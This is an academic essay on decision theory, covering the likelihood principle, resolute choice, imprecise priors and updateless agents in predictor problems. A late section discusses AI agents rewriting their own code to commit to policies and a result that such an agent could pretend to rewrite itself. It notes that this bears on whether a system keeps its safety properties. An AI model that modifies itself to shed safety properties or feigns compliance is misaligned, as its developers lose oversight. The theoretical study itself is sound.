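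If the instrument worked only one time in twenty, the statistician could reject the null hypothesis after every reading, even one far below zero, and the false rejection rate calculated before the measurement would still be 5%. The likelihood ratio, by contrast, does not depend on how often the instrument fails. A reading of 1.5 is always about 2.7 times as probable if μ is 2 as if μ is 0. The cut-off of 1.65 corresponds to a ratio of 3.7 and the cut-off of 1.28 to a ratio of 1.8, so the possibility of failure has roughly halved the likelihood ratio needed to reject the null hypothesis.

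Wakker traces the problem to a choice Neyman and Pearson made in 1933. They had found that, for two exact hypotheses, the best tests can be described either by a threshold for the likelihood ratio or by a false rejection rate and the highest power possible at that rate. They chose the error rate and the power as their criteria. If they had chosen the likelihood ratio, the chance of failure would not have affected the threshold.

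Wakker says that in practice most researchers look at the data before they settle on a procedure. He sympathises with them, since forgone-event independence is so natural that they follow it even though their theory forbids it. But he includes researchers who try several tests and report whichever one rejects the null hypothesis, which is much harder to defend. Someone who ignores a failure that did not occur still has a 5% error rate whenever the instrument works, but picking the test to suit the data removes that limit.

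Wakker calls his paper a defence of the likelihood principle, but forgone-event independence does not imply that principle by itself. If forgone-event independence covers only real random mechanisms, Birnbaum's proof also needs sufficiency. All four dynamic principles together do lead to the likelihood principle, by way of expected utility with a fixed prior. A frequentist can therefore still choose 1.65 every time, both beforehand and afterwards. She satisfies forgone-event independence and dynamic consistency here, but may have to reject reduction. Wakker notes that some criticisms of sufficiency amount to rejecting reduction. Kalbfleisch's proposal appears to be an example, since it treats two experiments with the same probabilities differently if only one of them involved a physical coin flip.

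### Resolute and sophisticated choice

Resolute choice is McClennen's term for keeping to a plan without any outside device to enforce it. The economists Larry Epstein and Michel Le Breton pointed out in 1993 that Neyman–Pearson theory is a case of it. The main alternative for someone who rejects expected utility is sophisticated choice, which means predicting one's own later choices and planning around them. A sophisticated agent can violate dynamic consistency. In Wakker's example, a doctor about to open an envelope containing a test result says surgery is best if the result is positive. One minute later, the doctor sees that it is positive and says surgery is not best.

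The practical argument for resolute choice is that a sophisticated agent can do worse than necessary whatever happens. One of the 18 econometricians might prefer the $50 million gamble before the draw but know that she would take the $10 million if she saw a blue card. She would then pay a small amount not to see the colour before choosing, so free information would have negative value for her.

Jaffray (2013), in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, gives an example in which the agent ends up with a dominated plan. The following version uses round figures. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in unknown proportions. The agent dislikes unknown odds and values every bet by its lowest possible expected payoff. Someone is about to toss a fair coin and draw a ball, and the agent has two options:

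- It can accept a ticket now. The ticket pays $1, plus $100 if the coin lands heads and the ball is black, or if the coin lands tails and the ball is yellow.
- It can wait for the coin and then choose a bet. One bet pays $100 if the ball is red. The other pays $2, plus $100 if the ball is black (after heads) or yellow (after tails).

The ticket has a one-in-three chance of winning the $100, whatever the mixture of black and yellow, because the coin balances the two colours, so it is worth $34.33. If the coin lands heads, a bet on black is then worth only $2 to this agent, since there may be no black balls, while a bet on red is worth $33.33. The sophisticated agent foresees that it would bet on red after waiting, so it takes the ticket. But waiting and then betting on black after heads, or yellow after tails, would have paid $1 more than the ticket in every case.

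A resolute agent waits and gets the extra dollar. After heads it must bet on black, though it would prefer red if it considered only what lay ahead. Its choice after heads also depends on what it would have been offered after tails. Suppose there were no ticket, and the alternative to red after tails were another bet on black. The coin would then no longer balance the colours, and the best plan would be to bet on red after either result.

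McClennen describes resolute choice as cooperation between an agent's present and future selves. Jaffray asks why those selves should cooperate, since game theory predicts sophisticated choice for players who do not. He answers that they share many interests and cannot hide their intentions from one another. Resolute choice can also require more computation. An agent that ignores forgone branches can find its best plan by working backwards from the last decision, but a resolute agent may have to compare whole plans, and there can be far too many to compare.

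Machina's defence, in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (1989), is that an agent who has borne a risk need not feel the same afterwards as one who never faced it. He gives the example of a mother with one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but would rather toss a coin than give it to either outright. Once the coin lands in Abigail's favour, the mother prefers to give Abigail the treat, and it would be odd to insist that she be indifferent again or toss the coin a second time.

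Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, replies that the mother cares about fairness. Abigail getting the treat fairly is a different outcome from Abigail getting it unfairly, so the preference concerns what actually happens. This explains the mother's motives well, but it still depends partly on the forgone branch, since the toss was fair only because it could have favoured Benjamin. If outcomes can include facts like that, almost any choice can be made to satisfy forgone-event independence, so the principle needs some restriction on what an agent may reasonably care about, and Gustafsson accepts such restrictions.

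Wakker's objection to Machina is about timing. An agent that violates dynamic consistency lets its decision depend on events that may still happen, and it is understandable that those risks affect how it values its options. An agent that violates forgone-event independence lets its decision depend on events it knows will never happen. Wakker describes these as risks borne in the past and thinks the agent can forget them.

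Gustafsson asks why a resolute agent would keep to its plan. If adopting the plan makes the agent unable to do anything else, the agent has in effect bound itself, which was not an option in the original problem. Having adopted the plan is not in itself a reason to keep to it, and the considerations that favoured the plan may no longer apply. In Jaffray's example, the agent planned to bet on black after heads because a bet on yellow after tails would balance it. Once the coin has landed heads, the bet on yellow will not take place, so it cannot balance the bet on black. The agent might instead keep to the plan because it values not having been exploited, which Gustafsson compares to caring about sunk costs.

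These objections are strong against an agent that judges its options by what lies ahead but follows an old plan anyway. They do not refute the practical argument, because the agent that abandons its plan still ends up a dollar poorer whatever happens. Gustafsson would blame that loss on the agent's attitude to unknown odds. An expected-utility agent can avoid the loss without being resolute.

### Where the updateless agent fits

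An updateless agent also keeps to its plan, but it maximises expected utility. In Wakker's trees, the forgone branch leads to C whatever the agent chooses. The two plans are therefore worth

λ EU(P) + (1 − λ) EU(C) and λ EU(Q) + (1 − λ) EU(C).

The term for C is the same in both, so the updateless agent picks whichever of P and Q has the higher expected utility, just as an updating agent would. It satisfies all four principles. In the broken-instrument problem, its threshold does not depend on how often the instrument fails.

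In counterfactual mugging, by contrast, the value of the tails branch depends on whether the agent would pay after heads, so paying and refusing have no C in common. Independence compares only mixtures that share a C, and Wakker's trees illustrate forgone-event independence only for such mixtures. Neither condition, as he states it, applies to the agent's choice.

A stronger principle would require an agent to ignore forgone branches even when its present choice affects what it would have received in them. The updateless agent violates that principle when it pays. Wakker does not discuss predictors, so this extension of his principle is a reconstruction. He might well accept it, since he argues for forgetting past risks because the agent knows they will never materialise, and this reason applies equally to the tails branch after the coin has landed heads.

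But the stronger version of forgone-event independence can conflict with dynamic consistency, even for an expected-utility agent. In counterfactual mugging, paying is the better plan before the toss, but refusing is better after heads if the agent ignores the tails branch, so no choice satisfies both principles. The updateless agent pays and gives up the independence principle, while updating agents that refuse give up dynamic consistency. The Burks–Hammond argument cannot settle which agent is right, because it covers only cases in which the forgone branch is fixed.

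One of Gustafsson's objections to resolute choice also has less force here. An updateless agent follows a policy because the policy is best by its prior, not because it adopted the policy earlier. It may have made no plan before Omega appeared, and can work out the best policy for the first time after the coin has landed. It needs instead to justify still rating policies by its prior after it has learned more.

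### Agents without a single prior

An agent that has no single prior and keeps to its plan can violate the likelihood principle even when payoffs are separable. A common rule for such an agent is minimax, which picks the policy with the lowest worst-case expected loss. In statistics, the worst case is usually taken over all values of θ.

Suppose a statistician estimates a coin's probability of heads and wants to minimise the expected squared error. If there are x heads in n tosses, the minimax estimate is

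(x + √n/2) / (n + √n).

The rule's expected loss is the same for every θ. The rule also has the lowest possible average loss under a symmetric prior, the beta distribution with both parameters equal to √n/2. Any rule with a lower worst-case loss would have a lower average loss under that prior, which is impossible, so the rule is minimax. Nine heads in twelve tosses give an estimate of 0.694. The prior that justifies the rule becomes more concentrated around 1/2 as n, the planned number of tosses, increases.

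A single toss is enough to produce a conflict with the likelihood principle. If the toss is certain to take place, the minimax estimate is 3/4 after heads and 1/4 after tails. Now suppose there is a 50% chance that no toss takes place, as with Wakker's instrument. The minimax rule is then to estimate 1 after heads, 0 after tails and 1/2 if there is no toss. Its expected loss is

½ (½ − θ)² + ½ [θ(1 − θ)² + (1 − θ)θ²] = 1/8

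for every θ, and it is the best rule for someone who is sure that the coin always lands the same way but does not know which. The likelihood functions for heads in the two experiments are θ and θ/2. These are proportional, yet the estimate is 3/4 in one experiment and 1 in the other.

The change makes sense as part of a plan. If there is no toss, an estimate of 1/2 does worst when θ is 0 or 1. The statistician compensates by choosing estimates that do best for those values when there is a toss. If she had kept 3/4 and 1/4, her worst-case loss would have been 5/32 instead of 4/32. Each loss depends only on the estimate she gives in that branch, so payoffs are separable. But the agreement result also relies on adding up the branches with fixed weights. Under the minimax rule, the weights come from whichever θ is worst for the whole plan, and changing the estimate in one branch can change which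 θ is worst.

The same problem arises for agents that represent their uncertainty by a set of priors. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities*, the standard way to update such a set is to condition every member that gave the evidence a positive probability. An agent that does this and then applies the minimax rule ignores forgone branches, but it may learn nothing. If the set contains every prior over θ, then after nine heads and three tails it still contains distributions concentrated near any value between 0 and 1. The agent's estimate is therefore still 1/2, as it would be after a thousand heads in a row, so the agent is useless for estimating θ even though it obeys the likelihood principle.

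*Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2014) analyses a case with a more informative set. An agent must predict whether Y is 0 or 1, and loses 1 for a wrong prediction. It knows that Y is 1 with probability 2/3. Before predicting, it sees X, which is also 0 or 1 and may be related to Y in any way. For example, a doctor might know that two-thirds of patients have an infection, and check for a rash without knowing how the rash is related to the infection.

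Before seeing X, the agent's best plan is to predict that Y is 1 whatever X is, for an expected loss of 1/3. Once it has seen X and conditioned every distribution in its set, the probability that Y is 1 could be anything from 0 to 1. To limit its worst-case expected loss, it chooses its prediction by tossing a fair coin, for an expected loss of 1/2. This happens whichever value of X it sees, so the agent knows in advance that it will abandon its plan, and it would accept some extra loss to avoid seeing X.

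Here too, the best action after one observation depends on what the agent would do after the other, as in counterfactual mugging, but without a predictor. If the agent will predict 1 after X = 1, then its best choice after X = 0, judged before X is observed, is also to predict 1. But if it will toss a coin after X = 1, predicting 1 after X = 0 gives a worst-case loss of 2/3, because Y may tend to be 0 exactly when X is 0. Tossing a coin in both cases would be better.

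Grünwald and Halpern explain the change of mind by imagining a bookie who chooses a distribution from the set to make the agent lose. If the bookie must choose before X is revealed, the original plan is best, both before and after the observation. If the bookie can choose after seeing X, tossing a coin is best, again both before and after. On their view, the apparent inconsistency comes from confusing these two games. Most statisticians face no bookie, and the relation between a rash and an infection is fixed before the doctor looks. The first game therefore usually seems the better model, which favors keeping to the plan.

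*Relative Maximum Likelihood Updating of Ambiguous Beliefs* (2019) notes that, for agents sensitive to unknown odds, no updating rule can in general preserve both dynamic consistency and forgone-event independence. The rule it proposes gives up dynamic consistency, which people often violate in experiments anyway. Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff instead designed rules that preserve dynamic consistency and let forgone branches matter. Hill's *Dynamic Consistency and Ambiguity* (2013) argues that the conflict disappears if dynamic consistency covers only the contingencies the agent itself envisages and plans for, not ones a theorist selects.

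Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider found a condition on the set of priors, called rectangularity, that preserves both principles. A set is rectangular if combining the probabilities of X from one member with the probabilities of Y given each value of X from any members always produces a distribution in the set. Grünwald and Halpern prove that, with such a set, an agent that conditions and then applies the minimax rule always ends up with a plan that was also minimax before conditioning. The set in their prediction example is not rectangular, and to make it rectangular the agent would have to add every possible distribution over X and Y, including some in which Y is never 1. The agent would then toss a coin from the start and never change its mind, but only because it had discarded the one probability it knew.

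## Whether updateless choice violates the likelihood principle

An updateless agent with a single prior has no worst case to guard against. If payoffs are separable, it takes the same action after any two outcomes with proportional likelihood functions, as an updating agent does. Its choices could violate the likelihood principle only if its response to one observation affects what it receives after another.

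### A coin, a bet and a predictor

Neither literature seems to contain a case that tests this directly, so the following one was constructed by adding a predictor to the coin tosser's two plans.

A coin's probability of heads is either 0.5 or 0.75, and an agent considers these equally likely. If the tosses produce nine heads and three tails, someone offers the agent a bet. Accepting it gains 1 unit of utility if the probability is 0.75 and loses 1 if it is 0.5, and refusing it gains nothing. After any other result there is no bet, but a predictor who is always right gives the agent 0.05 units if it would have refused the bet. The agent knows these rules in advance, and knows whether the plan is to toss the coin twelve times or until the third tail.

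After nine heads and three tails, the posterior probability of 0.75 is again about 0.828 under both plans, so accepting has an expected value of 0.655. The updating agent accepts under both. The updateless agent compares policies by their value before the first toss:

| | Twelve tosses | Until the third tail |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of nine heads and three tails | 0.156 | 0.039 |
| Value of the policy of accepting | 0.102 | 0.026 |
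| Value of the policy of refusing | 0.042 | 0.048 |

Accepting is worth 0.655 times the probability that the bet is offered, and refusing is worth 0.05 times the probability that it isn't. The updateless agent therefore accepts under the twelve-toss plan and refuses under the third-tail plan. In 1,000 repetitions of the third-tail plan, the bet would be offered about 39 times. An agent that accepted it would gain about 26 units, while one that refused would collect about 48 from the other 961 repetitions.

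For any payment between about 0.027 and 0.121, the agent acts differently under the two plans because their likelihood functions differ by a factor of 4. With separable payoffs, that factor cancels for both agents. Here it multiplies the value of the bet but not the value of the predictor's payments, which arrive after other results. The predictor doesn't have to be perfect. With a payment of 0.05, the agent still refuses under the third-tail plan if the predictor is right more than about 77% of the time, whichever policy the agent has.

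The factor of 4 comes only from counting the orders that each plan allows. Suppose the predictor instead chose one exact series that fits both plans, and paid after any other series if the agent would have refused a bet on seeing the chosen one. That series has a probability of about 0.0007 under both plans, so the agent would refuse the bet under both. The plan therefore affects the updateless agent's choice only through the predictor's rule.

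### Evidence, action and forgone branches

Updateless choice does not violate the likelihood principle as a claim about evidence. The updateless agent can report a posterior of 0.828 under both plans, and a likelihood ratio of 4.8 in favour of 0.75. When it refuses the bet, it still accepts that the coin is probably biased.

An observer could easily miss this, because people often infer degrees of belief from bets. Someone who saw the agent refuse an even-money bet on 0.75 would conclude that it gave that value a probability of at most one half. But betting seems to be a poor guide to belief when a third party pays for refusals. A philosopher who defines belief as a disposition to bet might insist that the agent's beliefs differ between the two plans. On that definition, its beliefs about the coin would also change if the predictor cut the payment from 0.05 to 0.02, even though the payment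 has nothing to do with the coin.

The principle can also be read as a rule for action, under which an agent should do the same thing after any two outcomes with proportional likelihood functions. The updateless agent breaks this rule because it acts differently under the two plans, even though the prior, the bet and the payment are the same.

Updateless choice might not violate the principle as Gandenberger defines it. He counts a method as a violation only if it can give different outputs for equivalent data "without a difference in utilities, prior opinions, or background knowledge". Knowledge of the tosser's plan can't count as background knowledge, or frequentist methods wouldn't violate the principle either. A defender of the updateless agent has to argue that the utilities differ.

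The utilities under the two plans can be made to differ by treating the updateless agent as an updating agent that receives a bonus for refusing. To match the updateless agent's behavior at nine heads and three tails, the bonus must be 0.05 × 0.844/0.156, or about 0.27, under the twelve-toss plan, and about 1.23 under the third-tail plan. Accepting is worth 0.655 under both plans, so an agent with these utilities would accept under the first and refuse under the second, without violating the rule as Gandenberger qualifies it. But nobody actually pays this bonus, and it differs between the plans only because its formula contains the probability of the observed result, including the constant that the likelihood principle treats as irrelevant. If that counts as a difference in utilities, a frequentist could excuse almost any dependence on the sample space in the same way.

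A better defence is that the rule was never meant for such cases. In Gandenberger's models, a utility function depends on the parameter and the method's output, so it cannot include a payment after some other outcome. He also mentions a restriction from the philosopher Jason Grossman, that utilities must be either independent of the observation or unimportant. Gandenberger thinks the principle needs this restriction when it is a claim about which methods people should use, but not when it is about evidence. The predictor's payments depend on the observation, so a rule with Grossman's restriction does not apply to them, and the updateless agent neither obeys nor breaks it.

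On a third reading, the principle forbids an agent to give any weight to forgone branches. Birnbaum's informal version, the irrelevance of outcomes not actually observed, can suggest this ban when applied to decisions. A single plan is enough to show that the updateless agent breaks it. Under the twelve-toss plan, the agent accepts the bet only after weighing payments that it now knows it will not receive, and it would have refused if those payments had been 0.13 each.

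This ban is separate from the rule about equal actions. In the version with one exact series, the updateless agent refuses under both plans, so it treats equal likelihoods alike, but it refuses only because of forgone branches. The ban is closer to forgone-event independence, which requires that a choice not depend on such branches. Wakker applies that requirement only when the earlier uncertainty has not changed anything relevant to the choice, a condition he admits is somewhat circular. A defender of the updateless agent could argue that the predictor is a relevant change. However, Wakker's reason for ignoring forgone branches applies here as it does in counterfactual mugging, since after nine heads and three tails the predictor pays nothing whatever the agent does.

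The ban also doesn't follow from the ordinary axioms of expected utility. Statisticians are having a related argument about "counterfactual utilities", which depend partly on what would have happened if the decision-maker had chosen differently. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026) gives the example of a judge who can release a defendant or impose cash bail. About 86% of defendants would avoid rearrest under bail and 83% if released. If the two outcomes are independent, bail prevents a rearrest in about 14% of cases and causes one in about 12%. A judge who gives twice as much weight to the rearrests bail causes as to those it prevents will prefer release, even though the overall rearrest rate is higher.

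Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil had used the same numbers for a game of Russian roulette, where maximizing such a utility function means choosing the gun more likely to kill the player. They concluded that counterfactual utilities violate the standard axioms. Koch and colleagues prove that preferences based on counterfactual utilities satisfy the axioms when defined over everything that would happen under each decision, but can violate them when defined over actual results alone. Reducing counterfactual utilities to ordinary ones requires an additional axiom.

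So an agent can be coherent and still care about what did not happen. This helps the updateless agent only a little, because its case differs from the judge's. The judge cares about the people bail would harm and compares two decisions about the same defendant. The updateless agent cares only about payments it receives, and weighs them in cases where its observation would have been different. Coherence alone gives it no reason to refuse the bet.

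### Planning before the tosses and acting after them

Berger and Wolpert, who defend the likelihood principle at length, apply it to conclusions drawn from data already in hand. To predict a future observation, they include it among the unknowns, together with θ. They also allow an experimenter who is choosing a design to average over all the results it could produce, since the data aren't yet known.

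On this account, the agent's calculations before the first toss are unobjectionable. It may compare 0.026 with 0.048, find that refusing is the better policy under the third-tail plan, and sign a contract to refuse. An updating agent would also sign if the predictor would take the contract into account.

Berger and Wolpert accepted averaging over possible results when designing an experiment, because the results are still unknown. That reason no longer applies after the last toss, but the updateless agent keeps using the average. In this it resembles their "frequentist Bayesian". However, they objected to reporting a pre-data average as the accuracy of a conclusion, and the updateless agent does not do that. It uses the average to decide what to do, and can still report the ordinary posterior for the coin.

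Their exemption for design therefore does not cover the agent's refusal, but their principle does not rule it out either. To rule it out, they would need a further premise connecting evidence to action. The updateless agent rejects the usual one, that an agent should maximise expected utility given what it now knows.

### Two uses of the sample space

The coin tosser's plan affects the choices of both the frequentist and the updateless agent, but in opposite ways. A frequentist who bets that the coin is biased whenever a 5% test rejects fairness would refuse the bet under the twelve-toss plan and accept it under the third-tail plan, whereas the updateless agent accepts it only under the twelve-toss plan.

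The factor of 4 is responsible in both cases. It raises the p-value under the twelve-toss plan, which makes the result look less surprising. For the updateless agent, it makes the same result more probable, so the bet comes up more often and deserves more weight against the predictor's payments.

Without the predictor, the updateless agent accepts the bet under both plans, but the two p-values do not change. The frequentist's dependence on the plan comes from error probabilities, not payments.

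The p-value and the updateless agent's choice also depend on different features of the sample space. Shifting probability among the results that did not occur can change the p-value, even if the probability of nine heads and three tails stays the same under each value of θ. The agent's choice does not change, because the predictor pays the same amount after every result that did not occur, and the total probability of those results is fixed. If the predictor paid only after, say, twelve heads, the agent's choice would be sensitive to such shifts, but again only because of the payments.

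Gandenberger grants that a frequentist who follows Neyman can reply that the likelihood principle counts against a method only if a good method must track the evidence. The updateless agent can make the same reply more easily. It can use its prior to assess the evidence in a way that obeys the principle, and keep that assessment separate from its choice of action. It also has an obvious reason to consider outcomes that didn't occur, because someone would have paid it in them, whereas the frequentist still has to explain why the error rate should be fixed at 5%.

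Neither position does much to support the other. Updateless agents could be right to refuse the bet even if a stopping plan does not change the evidence, and Mayo's arguments about severe tests give no reason to turn down a favourable bet.

### Whether the agent should refuse

The argument for accepting the bet is that the agent can no longer gain anything by refusing. It has seen nine heads and three tails, the predictor will pay nothing, and the bet is worth 0.655 in expectation. If the agent refuses, it gives up that value for payments in situations it knows are not real. No other person or later version of the agent receives those payments.

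The agent's defenders will answer that refusers do better on average. Allan Gibbard and William Harper tried to rebut this kind of argument with an example that Meacham discusses in *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010). A person may take one or both of two transparent boxes. The second always contains $1,000. The first contains $1 million only if a predictor expected the person to take the first box alone. Causal and evidential decision theory both recommend taking both boxes, whatever the person sees in them. People who follow either theory therefore usually find the first box empty and leave with $1,000, while those who would take only the first box, full or empty, usually leave with $1 million. Gibbard and Harper thought this showed nothing about rationality, because irrational people will be rich if a predictor "rewards predicted irrationality richly".

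By the same reasoning, the predictor in the coin example simply pays people for being disposed to turn down a good bet. Meacham finds this reply unsatisfying. It shows that someone who takes both boxes can consistently explain away the wealth of those who take one, but it assumes that taking one box is irrational, which is the point in dispute.

The strongest argument for refusing is that the predictor rewards the agent's policy. An agent earns the payments if and only if it would refuse, however it reasons and whichever theory it accepts. Judging the agent only by its action after nine heads and three tails ignores most of its policy's effects.

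Proofs that an agent should simply pick the best act tend to exclude the possibility that the agent's decision theory directly affects its payoff. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, measures a decision theory by how well a population would do if someone imposed the theory on everyone, for instance through education. By this measure, the best theory tells each agent to maximise its own estimate of the payoff its act would cause. But this result assumes no such direct effect. The assumption fails in the coin example, because in 961 of 1,000 repetitions of the third-tail plan there is no bet to accept or refuse, and the agent's payoff depends entirely on what it would have done if there had been one.

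An agent can also learn to choose well when rewards depend on its policy. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) includes a test on Newcomb's problem, the version of the two boxes in which the first is closed. The agent chose a probability of taking only the closed box. Taking one box was the best policy if the predictor's accuracy was above 0.55, and taking both was best below that. The agent knew how the rewards worked and consistently found the best policy. This supports refusing the bet only indirectly, because in Newcomb's problem the agent chooses before it sees what is in the closed box. The coin example is hard because the agent already knows which outcome occurred.

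In an example from *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), Fiona receives a blackmail demand for $1,000 from someone who can predict her response. When she imagines refusing, she imagines a world in which she is the kind of person who refuses, and so was never blackmailed. That world is better than one in which she pays, so she refuses. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this means comparing worlds in which she observes different things, even if she does badly in the one that matches what she has actually seen.

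Fiona's reasoning is easier to accept than the coin agent's. If the blackmailer is a perfect predictor, people who would refuse never receive the demand, so nobody suffers the consequences of refusing. But the coin's outcomes do not depend on the agent's policy. An agent that would refuse the bet still sees nine heads and three tails about 4% of the time under the third-tail plan, and then it gives up 0.655. It has to argue that the loss is worth accepting for the payments in the other 96% of cases, even though it now knows that it is not in one of them.

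Meacham proposes a very similar rule, cohesive decision theory, under which an agent follows the overall strategy that is best by its initial degrees of belief. Several people asked him why the agent should do what seemed reasonable by its initial beliefs and not by its current ones. He replies that this objection begs the question if "reasonable" means maximising expected utility by current beliefs. He adds that the strategy does take account of what the agent has learned, because it can prescribe different acts for different states of knowledge. That is a fair reply to the charge that the agent ignores its evidence. The updateless agent remembers the tosses and refuses the bet because its policy prescribes refusal for that particular result.

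The reply leaves open which beliefs count as initial, and Meacham acknowledges that using the first ones an agent has seems arbitrary. In the coin example, suppose the plan is to wait for the third tail, but someone switches the agent on only after eleven tosses, which gave nine heads and two tails. If its first beliefs take those tosses into account, it puts the chance that the next toss is a tail, and so that the bet is offered, at 27%. The policy of accepting is then worth about 0.18 and the policy of refusing about 0.036, so the agent accepts. An agent with the same utilities that was switched on before the first toss would refuse, although both have the same evidence about the coin when the bet is offered.

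Meacham prefers to start from the beliefs an agent ought to have if it had no evidence at all. Both agents would then refuse. But this requires the agent switched on late to give weight to series of tosses that it has never considered possible. It cannot justify refusing as keeping to a plan it once had reason to make, so the case for refusing depends entirely on the claim that agents should evaluate policies, and should do so from that starting point.

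## What an AI agent gains and loses by choosing policies in advance

An AI agent may benefit from evaluating policies even if rationality does not require it. Other parties may be able to run copies of the agent, read its code or study its past decisions, and then treat it according to what they expect it to do. An agent known to keep to its plans can sometimes get better terms from these parties than one that reconsiders after every observation.

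### Why an updating agent might rewrite itself

A version of the game Chicken from *Open-minded updatelessness* by Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023) illustrates the gain. Two drivers head toward each other, and each can swerve or keep going. One driver, the predictor, perfectly predicts the policy of the other, an AI agent, and moves first. The agent gets 0 if only the predictor swerves, −1 if only the agent swerves, and −10 if they crash.

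An updating agent that sees the predictor keep going will swerve, because −1 is better than −10. The predictor foresees this and keeps going, so the agent gets −1. If the agent's policy is never to swerve, the predictor swerves and the agent gets 0. An updating agent that expects to play this game and can edit its own code therefore has a reason to become one that never swerves. Before Omega's coin toss, it would have a similar reason to become one that pays.

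This argument does not apply if payoffs are separable, because the two designs then act alike and the agent gains nothing by changing. A causal agent would also turn itself only into a hybrid that acts updatelessly towards predictions made after the change, since it cannot affect earlier ones. Finally, the argument does not settle what an agent should do if it never rewrote itself and now sees that the coin has landed heads.

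Self-modification also matters to developers, because a safety property is of little use if the system has a motive to remove it. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, an updateless agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. For any policy in which the agent rewrites itself, there is another in which it only pretends to, and then does whatever the rewritten agent would have done. The two policies are worth the same if payoffs depend only on outward behaviour.

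That assumption fails if, for example, a negotiating partner can verify a short fixed program but not a complicated reasoner. The proof also assumes that the agent works out its response to every possible observation in one calculation, which no realistic system can do. A second theorem covers an agent that picks its actions one at a time, but only if each self-modification changes a single response and the agent knows how good its best later action will be before it knows what that action is. Demski and colleagues compare the second condition to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. Both theorems measure the value of self-modification using the agent's own prior, so an agent with a foolish prior can still see no reason to modify itself.

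### A prior that stays in force

People who discuss counterfactual mugging usually assume that the agent's prior matches the story. Abram Demski argued in 2024 that a real agent would first have to learn that it was in such a situation. To learn this, it needs a broad prior that covers many possible worlds, including some very odd ones. An updateless agent never discards those worlds, so they can keep influencing its actions.

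With the stakes used earlier, a policy of paying Omega earns $4,950 more on average than a policy of refusing. Suppose the agent's prior assigns a probability of one in a thousand to another world, where someone pays $10 million to any agent that would refuse Omega in ours. Refusing then gains $10,000 in expectation from the other world and loses about $4,945 from ours, so the agent refuses. It refuses even if it has watched our world for years and is certain that it is not in the other one. In Demski's version of the example, the other world is inhabited by lizards who reward agents for updating.

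A defender of updateless choice can reply that the agent passes up the locally best action only when it has a good reason to, according to its prior. Demski answers that such a reason is good only if the prior deserves trust, and the usual thought experiments assume that it does.

The agent can still learn from evidence. Demski and colleagues describe a version in which Omega asks for $10 after heads and pays $100 after tails. The coin's bias is unknown, with every value equally likely, and the agent first sees some practice tosses. If Omega bases its payment on what the agent would do after the practice tosses it saw, the best policy is to estimate the chance of heads from them and pay only if the estimate is below 10/11. After ten heads in a row, the estimate is 11/12, so the agent refuses. But if Omega bases its payment on how often the agent would pay across all possible results of the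 practice tosses, the best policy is to pay regardless of the results.

An updateless agent learns normally unless its prior links one branch to another, but a broad prior probably contains many such links.

Demski therefore considered a condition called eventual learning. At any time, the agent follows the policy that is best according to what it would have believed at some earlier time, and that earlier time must keep advancing without limit. Suppose the earlier time is always one year ago. Omega tosses a coin once, it lands heads, and Omega asks the agent for $100 every week. Had the coin landed tails, Omega would have given the agent $10,000 every week, provided the agent would have paid after heads. An ordinary updateless agent pays forever. The agent with the one-year lag pays for a year and then stops, because the beliefs it uses now include the fact that the coin landed heads. If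 Omega instead tosses a new coin every week, the same agent always pays, because each toss is less than a year old when Omega asks.

The eventual learning condition brings back some of the inconsistency that updateless choice was meant to remove. Before the single toss, the agent can foresee that it will stop paying after a year and so lose $10,000 a week in the tails branch, which gives it a reason to rewrite itself. Demski used the condition mainly to show how easily an updateless agent can refuse to learn, and did not insist that rationality requires it.

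The difficulty is greater for an agent that learns by thinking as well as by observing. Before it has reasoned much, its beliefs about mathematics or the consequences of its own code may be almost arbitrary, and the policy that looks best under those beliefs may be too.

An agent also needs more than the probabilities of events to evaluate a policy. In *The Happy Dance Problem*, an agent has a 50% chance of getting some money. Getting the money is worth $1,000 if the agent stays still and $900 if it does an embarrassing dance. Its prior assigns 40% to getting the money and dancing, and 10% to getting the money and staying still. If it evaluates each policy by ruling out the outcome that contradicts it, dancing seems to be worth $400 and staying still only $167, because ruling out the dance removes most of the cases in which the agent gets the money. The proposed remedy is to extend the prior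 to cover what the agent would do after observations it does not make, but it is unclear where those probabilities should come from.

### Deciding what to update on

Martín Soto describes a trade-off between learning and commitment. In the game of Chicken, a driver who waits to see what the other does can avoid a crash, but lets the other driver dictate the result. A driver who commits before finding anything out may win, but if both drivers reason this way, they both commit and crash. An agent can't escape the trade-off by looking at the information first and then deciding whether to use it, because that decision would itself depend on the information. Soto doubts that there is a simple rule for what to update on, or that superintelligent systems would all settle on the same one.

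Information can't harm an ideal updateless agent, but only if the agent can work out its whole policy before it looks, so that the policy already covers everything it might learn. An agent that has to learn and think to find a good policy does face Soto's trade-off.

Macé and colleagues propose that an agent should revise its prior when it thinks of a possibility it had never considered, but not when it gets evidence about possibilities it had already considered. Suppose the agent in Chicken plans never to swerve, then sees the other driver keep going and realizes for the first time that the driver might be crazy and keep going regardless. The agent then works out what probability p it should have given to a crazy driver at the start, and which policy would have been best. Never swerving is worth −10p and swerving is worth −1, so the agent swerves if p is above 1/10.

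A sane predictor can exploit this by continuing in order to give the agent the idea. The agent then gets −1, where a more stubborn agent would have got 0. Macé and colleagues conclude that an agent cannot always both follow the best policy by its revised prior and avoid being exploited in this way, and they prefer following the policy. Their proposal helps an agent whose prior left something out, but it does not help with odd worlds that the prior included from the start.

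Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of agents that prepare for the worst case over a set of hypotheses, offers a different compromise. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, each hypothesis consists of probabilities μ and a running total b. If g is the payoff and L is 1 in the branches that fit an observation and 0 in the others, the observation changes the hypothesis, before rescaling, from

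(μ, b) to (μL, b + μ((1 − L)g)).

The agent updates on everything it sees, which removes the forgone branches from its probabilities, but it still adds what it would have earned in them to the total. Those earnings can therefore affect which hypothesis is the worst case. With a single hypothesis, the rule reduces to ordinary Bayesian updating.

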